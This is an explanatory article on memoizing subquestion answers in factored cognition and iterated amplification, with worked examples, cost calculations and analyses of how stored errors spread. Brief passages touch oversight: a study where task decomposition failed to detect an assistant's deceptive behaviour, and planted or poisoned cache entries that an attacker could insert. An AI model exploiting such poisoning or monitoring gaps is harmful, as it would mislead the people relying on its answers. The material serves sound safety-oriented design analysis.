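# Memoization and reuse of subquestion answers in factored cognition

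## Question trees and stored answers

Factored cognition is a method for solving hard tasks by splitting the thinking into small pieces and giving each piece to a worker who sees little or none of the rest. The research non-profit Ought developed it from about 2018, building on proposals by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The workers were people at first and later language models. A hard question becomes the root of a question tree. Below it are the subquestions that help to answer it, then their own subquestions, and so on down to questions that a worker can answer directly. The same subquestions often come up more than once, within one tree or across many. A system can store what a worker did the first time and reuse it, which saves work but also passes on any mistake the worker made.

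Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the method with a thought experiment. With 15 minutes and a computer, a person can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but cannot learn an unfamiliar field of physics well enough to answer a question about it. The person is then given 100 equally capable assistants, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back immediately. Each assistant is given 100 assistants as well, which makes 10,100 helpers in two layers, none of whom needs to know the root question. Ought also wanted the pieces small and separate because, if people think in explicit steps with little information in front of them at each step, a record of those steps can serve as training data for a machine learning system.

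Some tasks don't split well into subtasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual and reading-comprehension questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about but lost the question of whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. Storing answers doesn't help with such a task, because it only reduces the work needed to run a question tree that already succeeds.

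### A small tree, step by step

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses H to mean a human worker who has 15 minutes for a short task, or a model in the human's place. Its worked example is the question "What is 351 * 5019?"

H sees a workspace, which records the work on one question. It has three parts: the question, a body that collects subquestions and their answers, and a response, which ends the work once H writes it. The body and response start empty. H asks for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019. A separate H answers each subquestion in a new workspace with the same three parts, which starts with only that subquestion. The answers then appear in the body of the first workspace.

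Ought shows the root workspace only. If H takes one action at a time, and the workers below the root reply without splitting their questions further, the whole tree takes seven calls to H:

| Workspace | What H sees | What H does |
|---|---|---|
| 351 × 5019 | The question | Asks for 300 × 5019 |
| 300 × 5019 | The question | Replies 1,505,700 |
| 351 × 5019 | The question and one answer | Asks for 50 × 5019 |
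| 50 × 5019 | The question | Replies 250,950 |
| 351 × 5019 | The question and two answers | Asks for 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 |
| The sum | The question | Replies 1,761,669 |
| 351 × 5019 | The question and three answers | Replies 1,761,669 |

The middle column lists contexts. A context is exactly what H sees of a workspace at one moment. H responds to it with an action, which can be asking a subquestion, opening a piece of data, or replying. The root workspace goes through four contexts because every new answer changes what H sees.

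With real people, the root worker's 15 minutes would run out while the workers below were still busy. Stopping the clock would give that worker extra time to think. Ought preferred to stop the clock and also change the worker, so that one person works up to the first subquestion, another takes over the workspace when the answer arrives, and so on. Anything the first person had in mind but did not write down is lost. Changing workers matters a good deal for reuse because each action then comes from a fresh worker who knows only the context, so apart from differences between people, the action depends only on that context.

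Without pointers, workers have to pass on all information as plain text, and nobody can read a book or a list of a million items in 15 minutes. Pointers remove this limit by letting a worker pass on a reference to data without opening it. In Ought's notation, a worker who writes "What is [300] * [5019]?" hands over two pointers, and the next worker sees "What is #1 * #2?" That worker can ask another worker whether #1 equals 1 without learning the number, or can open #2 and see 5019. A book can be stored as a chain of pointers, each of which opens to about a sentence of text and a pointer to the rest.

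### Why calls to the human are scarce

Ought writes f(x, n) for a procedure that solves a task x with at most n calls to H. In the simplest case this is just H(x), whatever one worker can do alone. If H may call further workers, who may call others in turn, and n has no limit, the result is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without end. Nobody can run HCH, but iterated amplification, a training scheme that Christiano proposed, is meant to approximate it with a machine learning model. In the amplification step, H answers a question by putting subquestions to several copies of the model and combining their answers. In the distillation step, a fast model is trained to give the combined answer in a single call. That model then replaces the copies H consulted, and the cycle repeats. Ajeya Cotra's summary,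 *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, notes that the amplified system takes far more time and resources than the model alone, and distillation is meant to reduce both. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) explains that without distillation, the number of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Copies of a model run quickly and in parallel, while a person's time is slow and expensive, so the scheme has to use few human calls. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested it on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a graph. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers, which would have been too many for an outside expert to supply. Amplification needed between 6,000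 and 24,000 calls to H per problem, because a second model, H′, learned to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, then replaced H for most of the training.

At the full 15 minutes each, even 24,000 calls would take 6,000 hours of human work, or about three years of full-time employment. H was a hand-coded algorithm in these experiments, so they did not test whether people can split real problems, and Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

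### Memoization

Memoization means saving the result for an input and returning it when the same input comes again. The idea goes back to Michie's *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning* (1968). Michie wanted programs to become more efficient as they ran. In his scheme, a function has a "rule part", which computes a value, and a "rote part", a lookup table, and "each evaluation by rule adds a fresh entry to the rote". In Michie's human version, someone who must work out highest common factors on demand can speed up by keeping a card index of past results. Popplestone (1998), whose routines Michie had used, later summarised the paper under the same title.

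Memoization helps more when the same calls repeat often. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, and Stanford's course handout *Memoization* (2019) shows that a simple recursive program for the 40th computes the 33rd from scratch 21 times. If the program stores its answers in a table, it computes the 33rd only once. According to the handout, memoization does little when nearly all the calls are different, as in listing every ordering of a set.

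In factored cognition, the rule part is a person, H. Ought proposed saving each of H's responses in a table with its input, and checking the table before each new call. Caching doesn't let a tree solve anything it couldn't already solve with unlimited calls, so Ought put it outside the main scope of its review, among the mechanisms that matter for practical systems.

Suppose someone asks for 351 × 5019 and then for 451 × 5019, split in the same way. The root contexts of the second tree are new because they contain 451, but "What is 50 × 5019?" was already answered in the first tree, so one of the seven calls can be skipped. If someone asks for 351 × 5019 again, all seven can be skipped. Treating H as a function is a simplification, because two people may respond differently to the same context, and the table will keep returning whichever response it holds.

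Distillation loosely resembles memoization. Christiano and colleagues compare training methods of this kind to dynamic programming, in which a program builds a solution from saved results for smaller problems, but with neural networks in place of the lookup tables. Unlike a table, which returns only saved answers, a network will also answer a question that nobody has asked before, though the answer may be wrong.

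### Stored actions and stored answers

A stored action is H's saved response to one context, which the system replays when that context recurs. A stored answer is the saved final answer to a whole subquestion, and it replaces the tree below that subquestion.

Suppose the worker on 300 × 5019 first asked for 3 × 5019, received 15,057, and then replied 1,505,700. This took three calls to H, two in this workspace and one in the workspace below. When 300 × 5019 comes up again, a system with stored actions replays all three and rebuilds the tree, while a system with stored answers returns 1,505,700 after one lookup. Neither system needs any more human work, but the second does less computation.

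Pointers let the same actions apply to many different inputs. Ought gives the example of finding the length of a list. H sees "What is the length of list #1?" and asks whether #1 is empty. If it is, H replies 0. If not, H asks for the remainder of the list, then for the length of that remainder, then for one plus that length, and returns the result without opening its pointer. H never looks at the contents of the list, so the same actions work for any list. If each workspace restarts its pointer numbering, six contexts cover the question for lists of any length, not counting those needed to check for emptiness, find the remainder and add one. In effect, H has written a small program by example, which the system can run from then on.

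A stored answer about one list, such as its length, can't be reused for a different list. The lookup for a stored answer must therefore take account of the data behind the pointer, but the lookup for a stored action must ignore that data while the pointer stays closed.

Stored actions and stored answers also behave differently when something lower in the tree changes. If someone corrects the stored reply for 3 × 5019, the workspace above it will show a new number, no stored action will match the new context, and the system will call H again. A stored answer for 300 × 5019 stays the same until someone removes it. Ought's early prototype Patchwork stored actions. Recent systems that use language models to answer questions tend to store answers, and two from 2026 appear below.

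### When two questions count as the same

Any such table needs a rule for deciding whether an input has come up before. Popplestone's routines for Michie had the programmer specify the relation used for lookup and a maximum number of entries. For the factorial function, this relation was equality.

Exact matching in a question tree allows an answer to be reused only when the new context or question is identical to the old one. This is cautious but misses many chances for reuse, because "What is 50 × 5019?" and "What is 5019 times fifty?" count as different questions. Meaning-based matching, which engineers often call semantic caching, reuses an answer when a model judges that two differently worded questions have the same meaning. Ought had already suggested going beyond caching with software that learns when two questions in ordinary language are likely to be equivalent.

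*PRISMA* (2026) is a system of language-model agents for questions that need facts from several documents. Its Memoizer turns each subquestion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with the subquestions solved earlier in the same run, and returns the stored answer if the similarity reaches a set threshold. All the questions in a run share one store, which starts empty and is discarded at the end. A similar system, *DeFT-RAG* (2026), also reuses answers across questions, and has its model write subquestions that name everything they ask about. "When was the director born?" would not meet this requirement, because the answer depends on which film an earlier question was about.

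With a lower similarity threshold, the system finds more repeated questions but also makes more false matches, where it reuses an answer that was right for the old question but is wrong for the new one. For example, "What is 50 × 5019?" and "What is 50 × 5091?" look very similar, but their answers differ by 3,600.

Ought warned that one worker's wrong reply can spoil the root answer if the workers who use it are not careful enough, and this can happen even in a tree that stores nothing. With storage, the same wrong reply can reach every later tree that contains the question. The case for storing answers therefore depends on how much human or model work reuse saves and how much harm a single wrong stored answer does when many trees use it.

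## How much repeated work storing answers can remove in theory

Let N be the number of contexts in a question tree and D the number of distinct ones. Without storage, the tree takes N calls to H. With stored actions it takes D, so storage removes a fraction 1 − D/N of the human work. This is exact only if H would respond to the same context in the same way every time, and if the system saves each action before its context comes up again. The second condition can fail when many workers start at once, because several may receive the same question before anyone has answered it.

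Ought's tree for 351 × 5019 has seven contexts, all different, so N and D are both 7. Storing their answers can save work only if a second tree reuses them. Other trees contain many repeated contexts.

### Counting routes on a grid

In *Programming, Data Structures and Algorithms in Python*, Mukund counts the routes through a rectangular grid of streets on which one can only go up or right. There are 3,003 routes from (0, 0) to (5, 10). A formula gives this number directly, but it gets complicated when some crossings are closed. Closing (2, 4) leaves 1,743 routes. If a second crossing is also closed, one has to subtract the routes through each and add back those through both. A recursive method handles closed crossings easily, by counting zero routes to each of them. Every route to an open crossing comes from the crossing below it or the one to its left, so the number of routes to it is the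 sum of the numbers for those two.

A question tree can use the same idea in the other direction. Suppose a route starts at (0, 0) and has 20 steps, each up or right. To find how many routes continue from (3, 5), H asks how many continue from (4, 5) and how many from (3, 6), then adds the two answers. After 20 steps the route is complete, so H replies 1. If all the crossings are open, every question above the last level has two subquestions, so the tree contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,151 questions.

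Nearly all of these questions are repeats. A route can reach (1, 1) in two ways, so the question about (1, 1) comes up twice, each time with 524,286 further questions below it. The question about (10, 10) comes up 184,756 times. After k steps a route can be at only k + 1 different crossings, so the whole tree has 1 + 2 + … + 21 = 231 distinct questions.

With one call to H per question, N is 2,097,151 and D is 231. (If H takes one action at a time, each question with subquestions has three contexts, so N is 4,194,301 and D is 651.) At 15 minutes per call, the full tree would take about 260 years of full-time work, while answering only the 231 distinct questions would take 58 hours.

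Stored actions are enough to give the human this saving, but a machine still has to go through all two million questions. With stored answers, the machine goes below (1, 1) only once. It splits each of the 210 distinct questions above the last level into two subquestions once, so it handles 421 questions in all, including the root.

| | Calls to H, depth 20 | Questions the machine handles, depth 20 | Calls to H, depth 60 | Questions the machine handles, depth 60 |
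|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored | 2,097,151 | 2,097,151 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Stored actions | 231 | 2,097,151 | 1,891 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Stored answers | 231 | 421 | 1,891 | 3,661 |

At depth 20 the difference hardly matters, because a computer can do two million lookups quickly. At depth 60, H's share of the work is only 473 hours, but a machine that replayed a billion actions per second would need 73 years.

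The hit rate, the share of lookups served from storage, does not reliably indicate these savings. With stored answers, 190 of the 421 lookups at depth 20 (45%) are hits. With stored actions, the hit rate is above 99.9%, but the machine does far more work because each hit replaces only one action rather than a whole subtree.

### The link to dynamic programming

Dynamic programming is also fast because it reuses answers in this way. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Jeff Erickson's algorithms textbook, describes it as "recursion without repetition". The total work is the sum of the work on each distinct subproblem, assuming the answers it depends on are already stored. One of Erickson's examples is splitting a text without spaces into words. For a text of n letters, a simple recursive program may make about 2ⁿ checks of whether a piece of the text is a word, although the text contains only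 about n² different pieces.

Many dynamic programs start with the smallest subproblems and fill a table in a fixed order. Memoization starts from the root and saves answers as they arrive. The University of Illinois' *Backtracking and Memoization* (2020) recommends memoizing with a dictionary when the structure of the problem isn't known in advance, as in question trees, where nobody knows which subquestions H will ask. Starting from the root also avoids subquestions whose answers aren't needed. Mukund gives the example of a grid in which closed crossings just inside the border seal off the interior. Memoization skips the interior, while a program that fills the table row by row computes every crossing. He still prefers filling the table for ordinary programs because it usually runs faster, but when H fills it in, each unneeded entry can take 15 minutes.

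The savings can be just as large for language models. In *Recursion of Thought* (2023), a model splits a problem into separate contexts, much like a question tree. One problem is to find the longest series of digits that appears in the same order in two sequences, with gaps allowed. For two 32-digit sequences, the model would have to generate more than 10¹⁸ tokens (short pieces of text) if it reused nothing. The standard method only compares versions of the sequences shortened from one end, and there are 33 × 33 = 1,089 pairs of these. A prompt in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) instructs a model to save verified subquestion answers in a dictionary that persists across turns, and to build the final answer only by looking up those entries.

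### When almost every subquestion is new

A tree with the same shape as the grid tree may contain no repeated questions. Merge sort, which the University of Illinois lecture gives as an example of independent subproblems, sorts a list by sorting its two halves and merging the results. For a list of 1,048,576 different items, 20 levels of halving again produce 2,097,151 questions. Each question is about a different list, so N equals D and none can be answered from a table of stored answers.

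Stored actions can do better here if the workers use pointers. "Sort list #1" looks the same whatever the list contains, so H needs to show only once how to split a list and ask for its halves to be sorted. But a worker has to open two items to compare them, and merge sort never compares the same pair twice, so each comparison is a new context that H has to handle.

Research questions probably fall between the grid and the sorted list. Some subquestions, such as the population of a country, will come up in many branches, while others will depend on the details of one document or one argument. The calculation doesn't measure how common each type is, but it shows that the saving depends on how H splits the question and can't be predicted from the size of the tree.

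### Why automating 90% of the actions is not enough

In talks in April and May 2018, Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller argued that automating a fixed share of H's actions doesn't make an exponentially large tree feasible to work through. If software takes over 90% of the actions in a tree of depth 20, about 210,000 questions remain, which is 26 years of full-time work at 15 minutes each. Every further level doubles the tree, so at depth 24 the remaining tenth is 3.4 million questions, more than the entire depth-20 tree. Stuhlmüller concluded that a system has to automate entire subtrees.

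The argument applies to trees in which new contexts appear about as fast as the tree grows. Neither stored actions nor stored answers help enough there, because both need an earlier case to copy. The grid doesn't contradict this, even though storage removes 99.99% of its calls, because its D grows roughly with the square of the depth while N doubles with each level. The automated share therefore keeps rising as the tree gets deeper.

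Memoization was the first of several steps in Stuhlmüller's plan for automation. He expected it to help a lot if many contexts are as simple as those for working through a list.

After that, software would learn to imitate H in contexts that don't exactly match a stored one. Since nobody could fully automate H for general questions, the software would have to recognise when it could predict H's action well and leave other contexts to a person. It would also have to make very few errors, because one inappropriate action can set off a series of others. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a sequence of 100 actions has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Ought had studied this kind of prediction in a separate project and found it difficult to predict people's judgments well enough to be useful.

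The model H′ that Christiano and colleagues trained is also an imitator. It had to predict how H would respond to subanswers from X, the model that was learning to answer the questions. X's answers changed as it improved, which gave H′ new kinds of context, so the researchers had to keep updating H′ throughout training. A table of stored actions would have the same problem, since its entries stop matching when the subanswers change.

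The last step is distillation, which replaces whole subtrees, including ones that nobody has ever run. In the binary tree, each training example needs one worker and two calls to X, however deep a tree X already replaces. If every round of training succeeds perfectly, each round lets X replace a tree one level deeper, so after 20 rounds it answers as the tree of depth 20 would. Stuhlmüller said that doing this in rich domains would take much better machine learning than existed in May 2018, and that it would almost certainly not work in some domains. Distillation also requires that the amount of training data not grow exponentially, a problem he left open.

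### Lookup tables and distilled models

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders pointed out that if H only sees inputs from a finite set, one could record H's response to each and replace H with a table. He was discussing Christiano's proposal to show H so little at a time that no input could mislead H into sabotaging the system. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably would not. Saunders estimated that the smaller set corresponds to all two-word phrases from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and the larger to all phrases of about seven words. At 15 minutes per entry, H would need 12,500 years of full-time work to fill in the table for even the smaller set. In practice, a table can hold only responses to inputs that have already come up, which are a small part of the set.

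A distilled model has no such gaps, but the quality of its answers depends on its training. Christiano and colleagues note that the training questions have to cover all the subquestions H might ask as well as the questions people care about, and that a system designer would have to assemble such a collection for realistic tasks.

Filling each table entry takes one call to H, and looking it up later takes almost no computation. A distilled model takes a lot of computation up front and then one run per question. In the 2018 experiments, training with amplification took about twice as much computation per question as training on known correct answers, because the system had to produce its own targets. The model also processed a large body of facts once and then answered many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster. This kind of reuse works even if no question repeats.

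The table is more predictable than distillation because it returns exactly the answers it stores, and a person can check an entry before anyone relies on it. Distillation discards the tree, which leaves no record of steps to check. The trained model may also solve the task in a completely different way from H. Christiano and colleagues regard this freedom as important because many problems are easier to solve as a whole than in independent pieces.

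*CPU-ARC* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) combines features of both. It takes a problem that a language model has already solved, such as how many divisors 196 has, and has a model turn the reasoning into a program with the number as an input. The same program works for 144, which has 15 divisors instead of 9, and for requests worded differently. People can read and correct the programs, which matched leading language models on difficult mathematics and science problems. Building a program costs 12 to 84 times as much as the original reasoning, and running it is 16 to 291 times cheaper than calling the original model. At those prices, a program has to run about 13 to 90 times before it saves money.

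### Reuse across many trees

When a system keeps its table from one tree to the next, savings depend on how often different trees ask the same things. In a simple model, every subquestion is an independent draw from a fixed pool, and subquestion i comes up with probability pᵢ. The chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the chance that it has come up at least once is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding these chances over the whole pool gives the expected number of distinct subquestions:

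D(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, give the same formula for balls that land in boxes. With exact matching and an empty table at the start, H has to answer D(n) subquestions and the other n − D(n) are hits. For a pool of 1,000 equally likely subquestions, the formula gives:

| Draws | Subquestions H answers | Hit rate so far | Chance that the next draw is a hit |
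|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 632 | 37% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 993 | 80% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

The average hit rate is lower than the current one because it includes the early draws, when the table was nearly empty. A short trial of a storage system will therefore underestimate the savings from long use if the subquestions keep coming from the same pool.

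Real subquestions are unlikely to be equally common. *Infinite Cache, Finite Request Stream* (Cao, 1998) looks at stored web pages whose popularity follows Zipf's law, under which the tenth most popular page receives a tenth as many requests as the most popular one. The chance of a hit then grows with the logarithm of the number of requests, so each tenfold increase in requests adds about the same amount. If a pool of a million subquestions follows this law, the next draw has about a 53% chance of being a hit after 10,000 draws and 69% after 100,000, compared with 1% and 10% if all the subquestions were equally likely. The few very common subquestions produce hits early, after which the chance of a hit rises slowly because the remaining subquestions are rare.

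Gnedin and colleagues show that even with an infinite pool, the number of distinct types grows more slowly than the number of draws as long as the probabilities stay fixed, so the hit rate approaches 100%. Their proof also shows that D(n) is less than J plus n times the total probability of all types outside the J most common. For example, if 500 subquestions account for 60% of draws, H has to answer fewer than 4,500 subquestions in 10,000 draws.

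The model's independence assumption is weak because subquestions in one tree tend to be about one topic. A system may have many hits while it works on related questions and few when the topic changes. The formula also leaves out how much work each hit saves. Suppose 80 of 100 subquestions are hits that save one call each, while the 20 misses each need a tree of 100 calls. Storage then saves 80 calls out of 2,080, or about 4%, despite a hit rate of 80%. This could easily happen, because small factual questions are more likely to recur than large ones.

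### Varied wording and irrelevant detail

Suppose the table requires exact matches and people can phrase each of the 1,000 equally likely subquestions in five equally likely ways. There are then 5,000 different inputs, and the hit rate after 5,000 draws falls from 80% to 37%. Details that don't affect the answer multiply the inputs again. For example, a worker might write "For the comparison of two cars, what is 50 × 5019?" With four such additions for each wording, there are 20,000 inputs, and the hit rate falls to 12%.

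In the grid example, if each worker passed on the route so far as well as the current crossing, no two questions in the tree would be the same. D would rise from 231 to 2,097,151, although the extra information wouldn't change any of the answers. If the workspace displays how many calls a worker may still make, that number can also keep otherwise identical contexts from matching.

Differences in how people word their replies can also prevent reuse. If one person answers 50 × 5019 with "250950" and another with "It's 250,950", the contexts above them will differ. Storage reduces this problem because everyone who later asks the same question gets the first saved reply, so the contexts higher up are more likely to match.

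Workers can raise the hit rate by using standard wording and by leaving out details the next worker doesn't need or putting them behind pointers. But they have to judge which details are irrelevant before they know the answer. If a worker leaves the year out of a question about a country's population, more stored answers will match, but some will be for the wrong year.

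## How storing answers changes the effect of mistakes

A false match, such as retrieving a population figure for the wrong year, is one of four faults that can lead a tree to use a bad stored answer. The faults differ in which trees they affect.

| Fault | Example | Trees that get the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when stored | A worker replies 259,050 to 50 × 5019 | All that ask for 50 × 5019 |
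| False match | The system returns the answer to 50 × 5019 for 50 × 5091 | Those that ask for 50 × 5091 |
| Stale answer | The table holds last year's price of a stamp | Those that ask after the price has changed |
| Planted answer | A supplier saves a flattering answer about its own products | All that ask the question the supplier chose |

Workers make mistakes whether or not a system stores answers, but false matches arise only from storage. So do most stale answers, because a worker who looks up the price of a stamp each time will find the current one. Ought would let workers treat Google and Wikipedia as fixed sources if the information changes slowly compared with the time it takes to solve the problem. A table kept after the tree is finished needs a stricter condition, because the information must not change while the entry is in use.

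Storage lets a dishonest worker's false reply affect every tree that reuses it, instead of only one. If the table keeps the first reply it receives, an attacker who can guess a common subquestion has a reason to answer it first. The error rates below don't measure this risk, because they describe honest mistakes, and an attacker would pick the entry that does the most harm.

### Is H a pure function?

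Replaying a stored action makes sense if H would have taken the same action again. In the documentation for Ought's *Patchwork*, the developers assume that H is "a pure function from contexts to actions", meaning that H always takes the same action in the same context.

People don't always respond the same way to the same input. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators marked errors in descriptions of video clips and later marked some of the same descriptions again. On the Italian descriptions, their agreement with themselves ranged from 0.19 for missing names to 0.66 for English-sounding wording, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. These figures are rough, as each category had only 26 to 64 cases. Raters were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where their ratings of the same pairs of responses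 changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale after a long delay. An average change of 0.33 could still mean that a third of the ratings changed by one point, and in a question tree each of those would be a different action.

Researchers rarely measure how well annotators agree with themselves over time. According to a count reported in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-technology research give figures for this. One practitioner interviewed for the paper pointed out that people's understanding of a task changes as they work on it. A question tree also adds differences between people, because a new worker takes each action and Ought expected workers to differ in knowledge, motivation and ability.

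A language model in H's place also gives varying answers, even at temperature 0, where it should always choose the most likely next token. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different completions. The likely reason, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), is that servers process several users' requests together, and the batch size can change how the hardware carries out the arithmetic. The response therefore depends partly on other people's requests, which are not in the context. When Thinking Machines Lab used software that removed this effect, all 1,000 completions were identical.

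Storing answers makes H behave like a pure function by reusing the first response each time a question is repeated. That response is only one of those workers might have given, and it may not be typical. It may well be worse than average, because the table fills fastest at the start, when workers have had the least practice.

### One subquestion in a thousand trees

Suppose the same subquestion comes up in 1,000 trees, H answers it wrong 5% of the time, and a wrong answer makes the tree fail. If H answers it separately for each tree and the mistakes are independent, 50 trees fail on average. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so the number of failures will nearly always be between 30 and 70.

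If the system stores the first answer, H answers this subquestion only once. There is a 95% chance that no tree fails because of it and a 5% chance that all thousand do. The average number of failures is still 50, but the standard deviation is about 218.

The effect of storing an answer depends on what the trees are for. If each failure does the same harm regardless of the others, storage leaves the expected harm unchanged and saves 999 calls. An organisation that can cope with at most 100 failures would be worse off with storage, because fresh answers practically never cause more than 100 failures, while a stored answer does so 5% of the time. But if all thousand trees have to succeed, storage raises the chance of success from practically zero to 95%.

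Most tables will fall between these extremes. If the thousand trees form 100 groups of ten, and each group relies on a different stored answer, the standard deviation is 22. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) has a general formula for the variance of the share of correct answers. Applied to the number of failures among N trees, each with probability p of failing, it becomes:

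Variance = N p (1 − p) (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the trees' errors, which is 0 for independent answers and 1 for a single stored answer. At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 69, ten times as large as for independent answers. Fresh answers therefore reduce the standard deviation much less if the workers tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because they all consult the same website.

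Storage also makes errors harder to notice by comparing answers. Among a thousand fresh answers, about 50 will disagree with the rest, so anyone who compares them can see that the question is error-prone. A thousand lookups of one stored answer will all agree, whether it is right or wrong, and a worker who doubts the answer and asks again will get the same one back. But storage makes errors easier to find by checking against an outside source, because a check of any one tree will expose a wrong stored answer. With fresh answers, a check of 20 trees has a 36% chance of finding no errors.

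Distillation can make a wrong stored answer permanent. Suppose the training data contains a thousand answers to the same subquestion. If each was computed separately and 50 are wrong, a model that learns to give the most common answer will still be right. If all thousand are copies of one wrong stored answer, the model will learn that wrong answer.

### How a tree combines its answers

Within one tree, storage can either help or hurt. Suppose a tree uses the same fact in 20 places and needs it to be right in all of them, and each new answer has a 95% chance of being right. If the fact is worked out afresh in each place, the chance that all 20 answers are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If one stored answer is reused, the chance is 95%. Storage doesn't change the 36% chance when the tree needs 20 different facts, since each needs its own answer.

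Sometimes a repeated mistake cancels out. If a tree converts the prices of two cars into another currency at the same wrong exchange rate, the cheaper car still comes out cheaper. If two workers look up the rate separately and one gets it wrong, the order can reverse.

Voting has the opposite effect. A tree might ask the same question five times and take the majority answer. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree with one another, it fails if at least three of the five are wrong:

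10 (0.05)³(0.95)² + 5 (0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%

Looking up a stored answer five times returns the same answer each time, so the tree still fails 5% of the time. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), voting over several samples from one model has raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, but it brings no gain when the samples' errors are perfectly correlated. Storing the first sample and returning it every time would therefore eliminate the gain.

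*Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents a table that avoids this problem. The table holds a sequence of responses for each prompt, and the programmer marks each use as repeatable or independent. A repeatable use always starts at the beginning of the sequence and gets the same responses. An independent use takes the next response that no earlier independent use has taken, and the system calls the model if none are left.

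The researchers added the table to SpecFix, a program that repairs ambiguous descriptions of programming tasks. SpecFix should score the same description the same way each time, but each attempted repair has to be new, or the program could keep retrying one that had already failed. On 100 tasks, increasing the sample programs per description from 20 to 40 cost $0.84 with the stored responses and $1.68 without them. In a question tree, such a table could supply five separate answers when a question is put to a vote, and reuse a single answer when a fact is needed 20 times.

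### Voting before storing

Because errors accumulate as a tree makes more calls to H, Ought concluded that a system must amplify reliability along with capability. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano defines reliability amplification as the problem of combining several agents that each probably behave well into a group that is more likely to behave well. He was mainly concerned with agents that stop cooperating, but the calculation also applies to ordinary mistakes.

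In a scheme Christiano proposed in 2016, three agents discuss a decision and each suggests an action. They then vote for all the suggestions they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If two good agents can always outvote a bad one, the system fails only when two or more agents fail. If each agent independently fails with probability ε, the chance of this is about 3ε², or 0.7% for an error rate of 5%.

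Voting has to prevent more errors than the tree adds. If a single worker is wrong 5% of the time and an answer depends on ten subanswers, three votes on each subanswer leave a 7% chance that at least one is wrong, which is worse than the single worker's error rate. Five votes on each reduce the chance to about 1.2%.

The voters also have to recognise when they agree. Christiano gave the example of agents that choose at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If those with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%. Answers in ordinary language can have the same problem, so the system needs to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, much as it does when matching questions by meaning.

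Stored actions add another difficulty, because an action may be the first step of a plan that only one worker has in mind. The next worker can continue the plan only if the voters agree on both the action and the notes that explain the plan.

Voting depends mainly on the voters failing independently. Three identical agents can't correct each other's mistakes, and neither can five copies of a stored answer. A system that uses both voting and storage therefore has to vote first and then store the result.

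### Spending the saved calls

If the system votes on an answer before storing it, storage can easily save more calls than the vote adds. In the thousand-tree example, storage alone reduces the number of calls from 1,000 to one. Collecting five answers and storing the majority answer takes five calls and reduces the expected number of failures from 50 to about one. An expert could then spend two working days reviewing the answer, equivalent to 64 calls of 15 minutes, and the total of 69 calls would still be 93% fewer than without storage. Holding a separate vote in every tree would also reduce the expected number of failures to about one, but it would take 5,000 calls.

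Each of the first five trees can ask H separately and use the answer it gets without waiting for a vote. The system then stores the majority answer for the other 995. With this method, an average of 1.4 of the thousand trees fail.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a more economical rule, which is to keep asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and has a single rival, it wins with this probability:

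1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.95 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins 0.015% of the time. The vote takes 3.3 calls on average, so it uses fewer calls than a fixed vote of five and is also more reliable.

The 20-step grid tree has 231 distinct questions, and all the stored answers have to be right unless some errors happen to cancel. If H answers each question once and is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that all 231 answers are right is about seven in a million. Voting under Meyerson and colleagues' rule raises that chance to 97% and takes about 770 calls, or 190 hours of work. Without storage, the tree needs 260 years of work even with no voting.

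The researchers tested their rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The system chose each move by a vote among separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and gave each call only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. With k = 3, it made every move correctly. Storing answers would have saved nothing here, because no position recurs in the shortest solution. But a system that does store answers could use the same kind of vote before storing each one.

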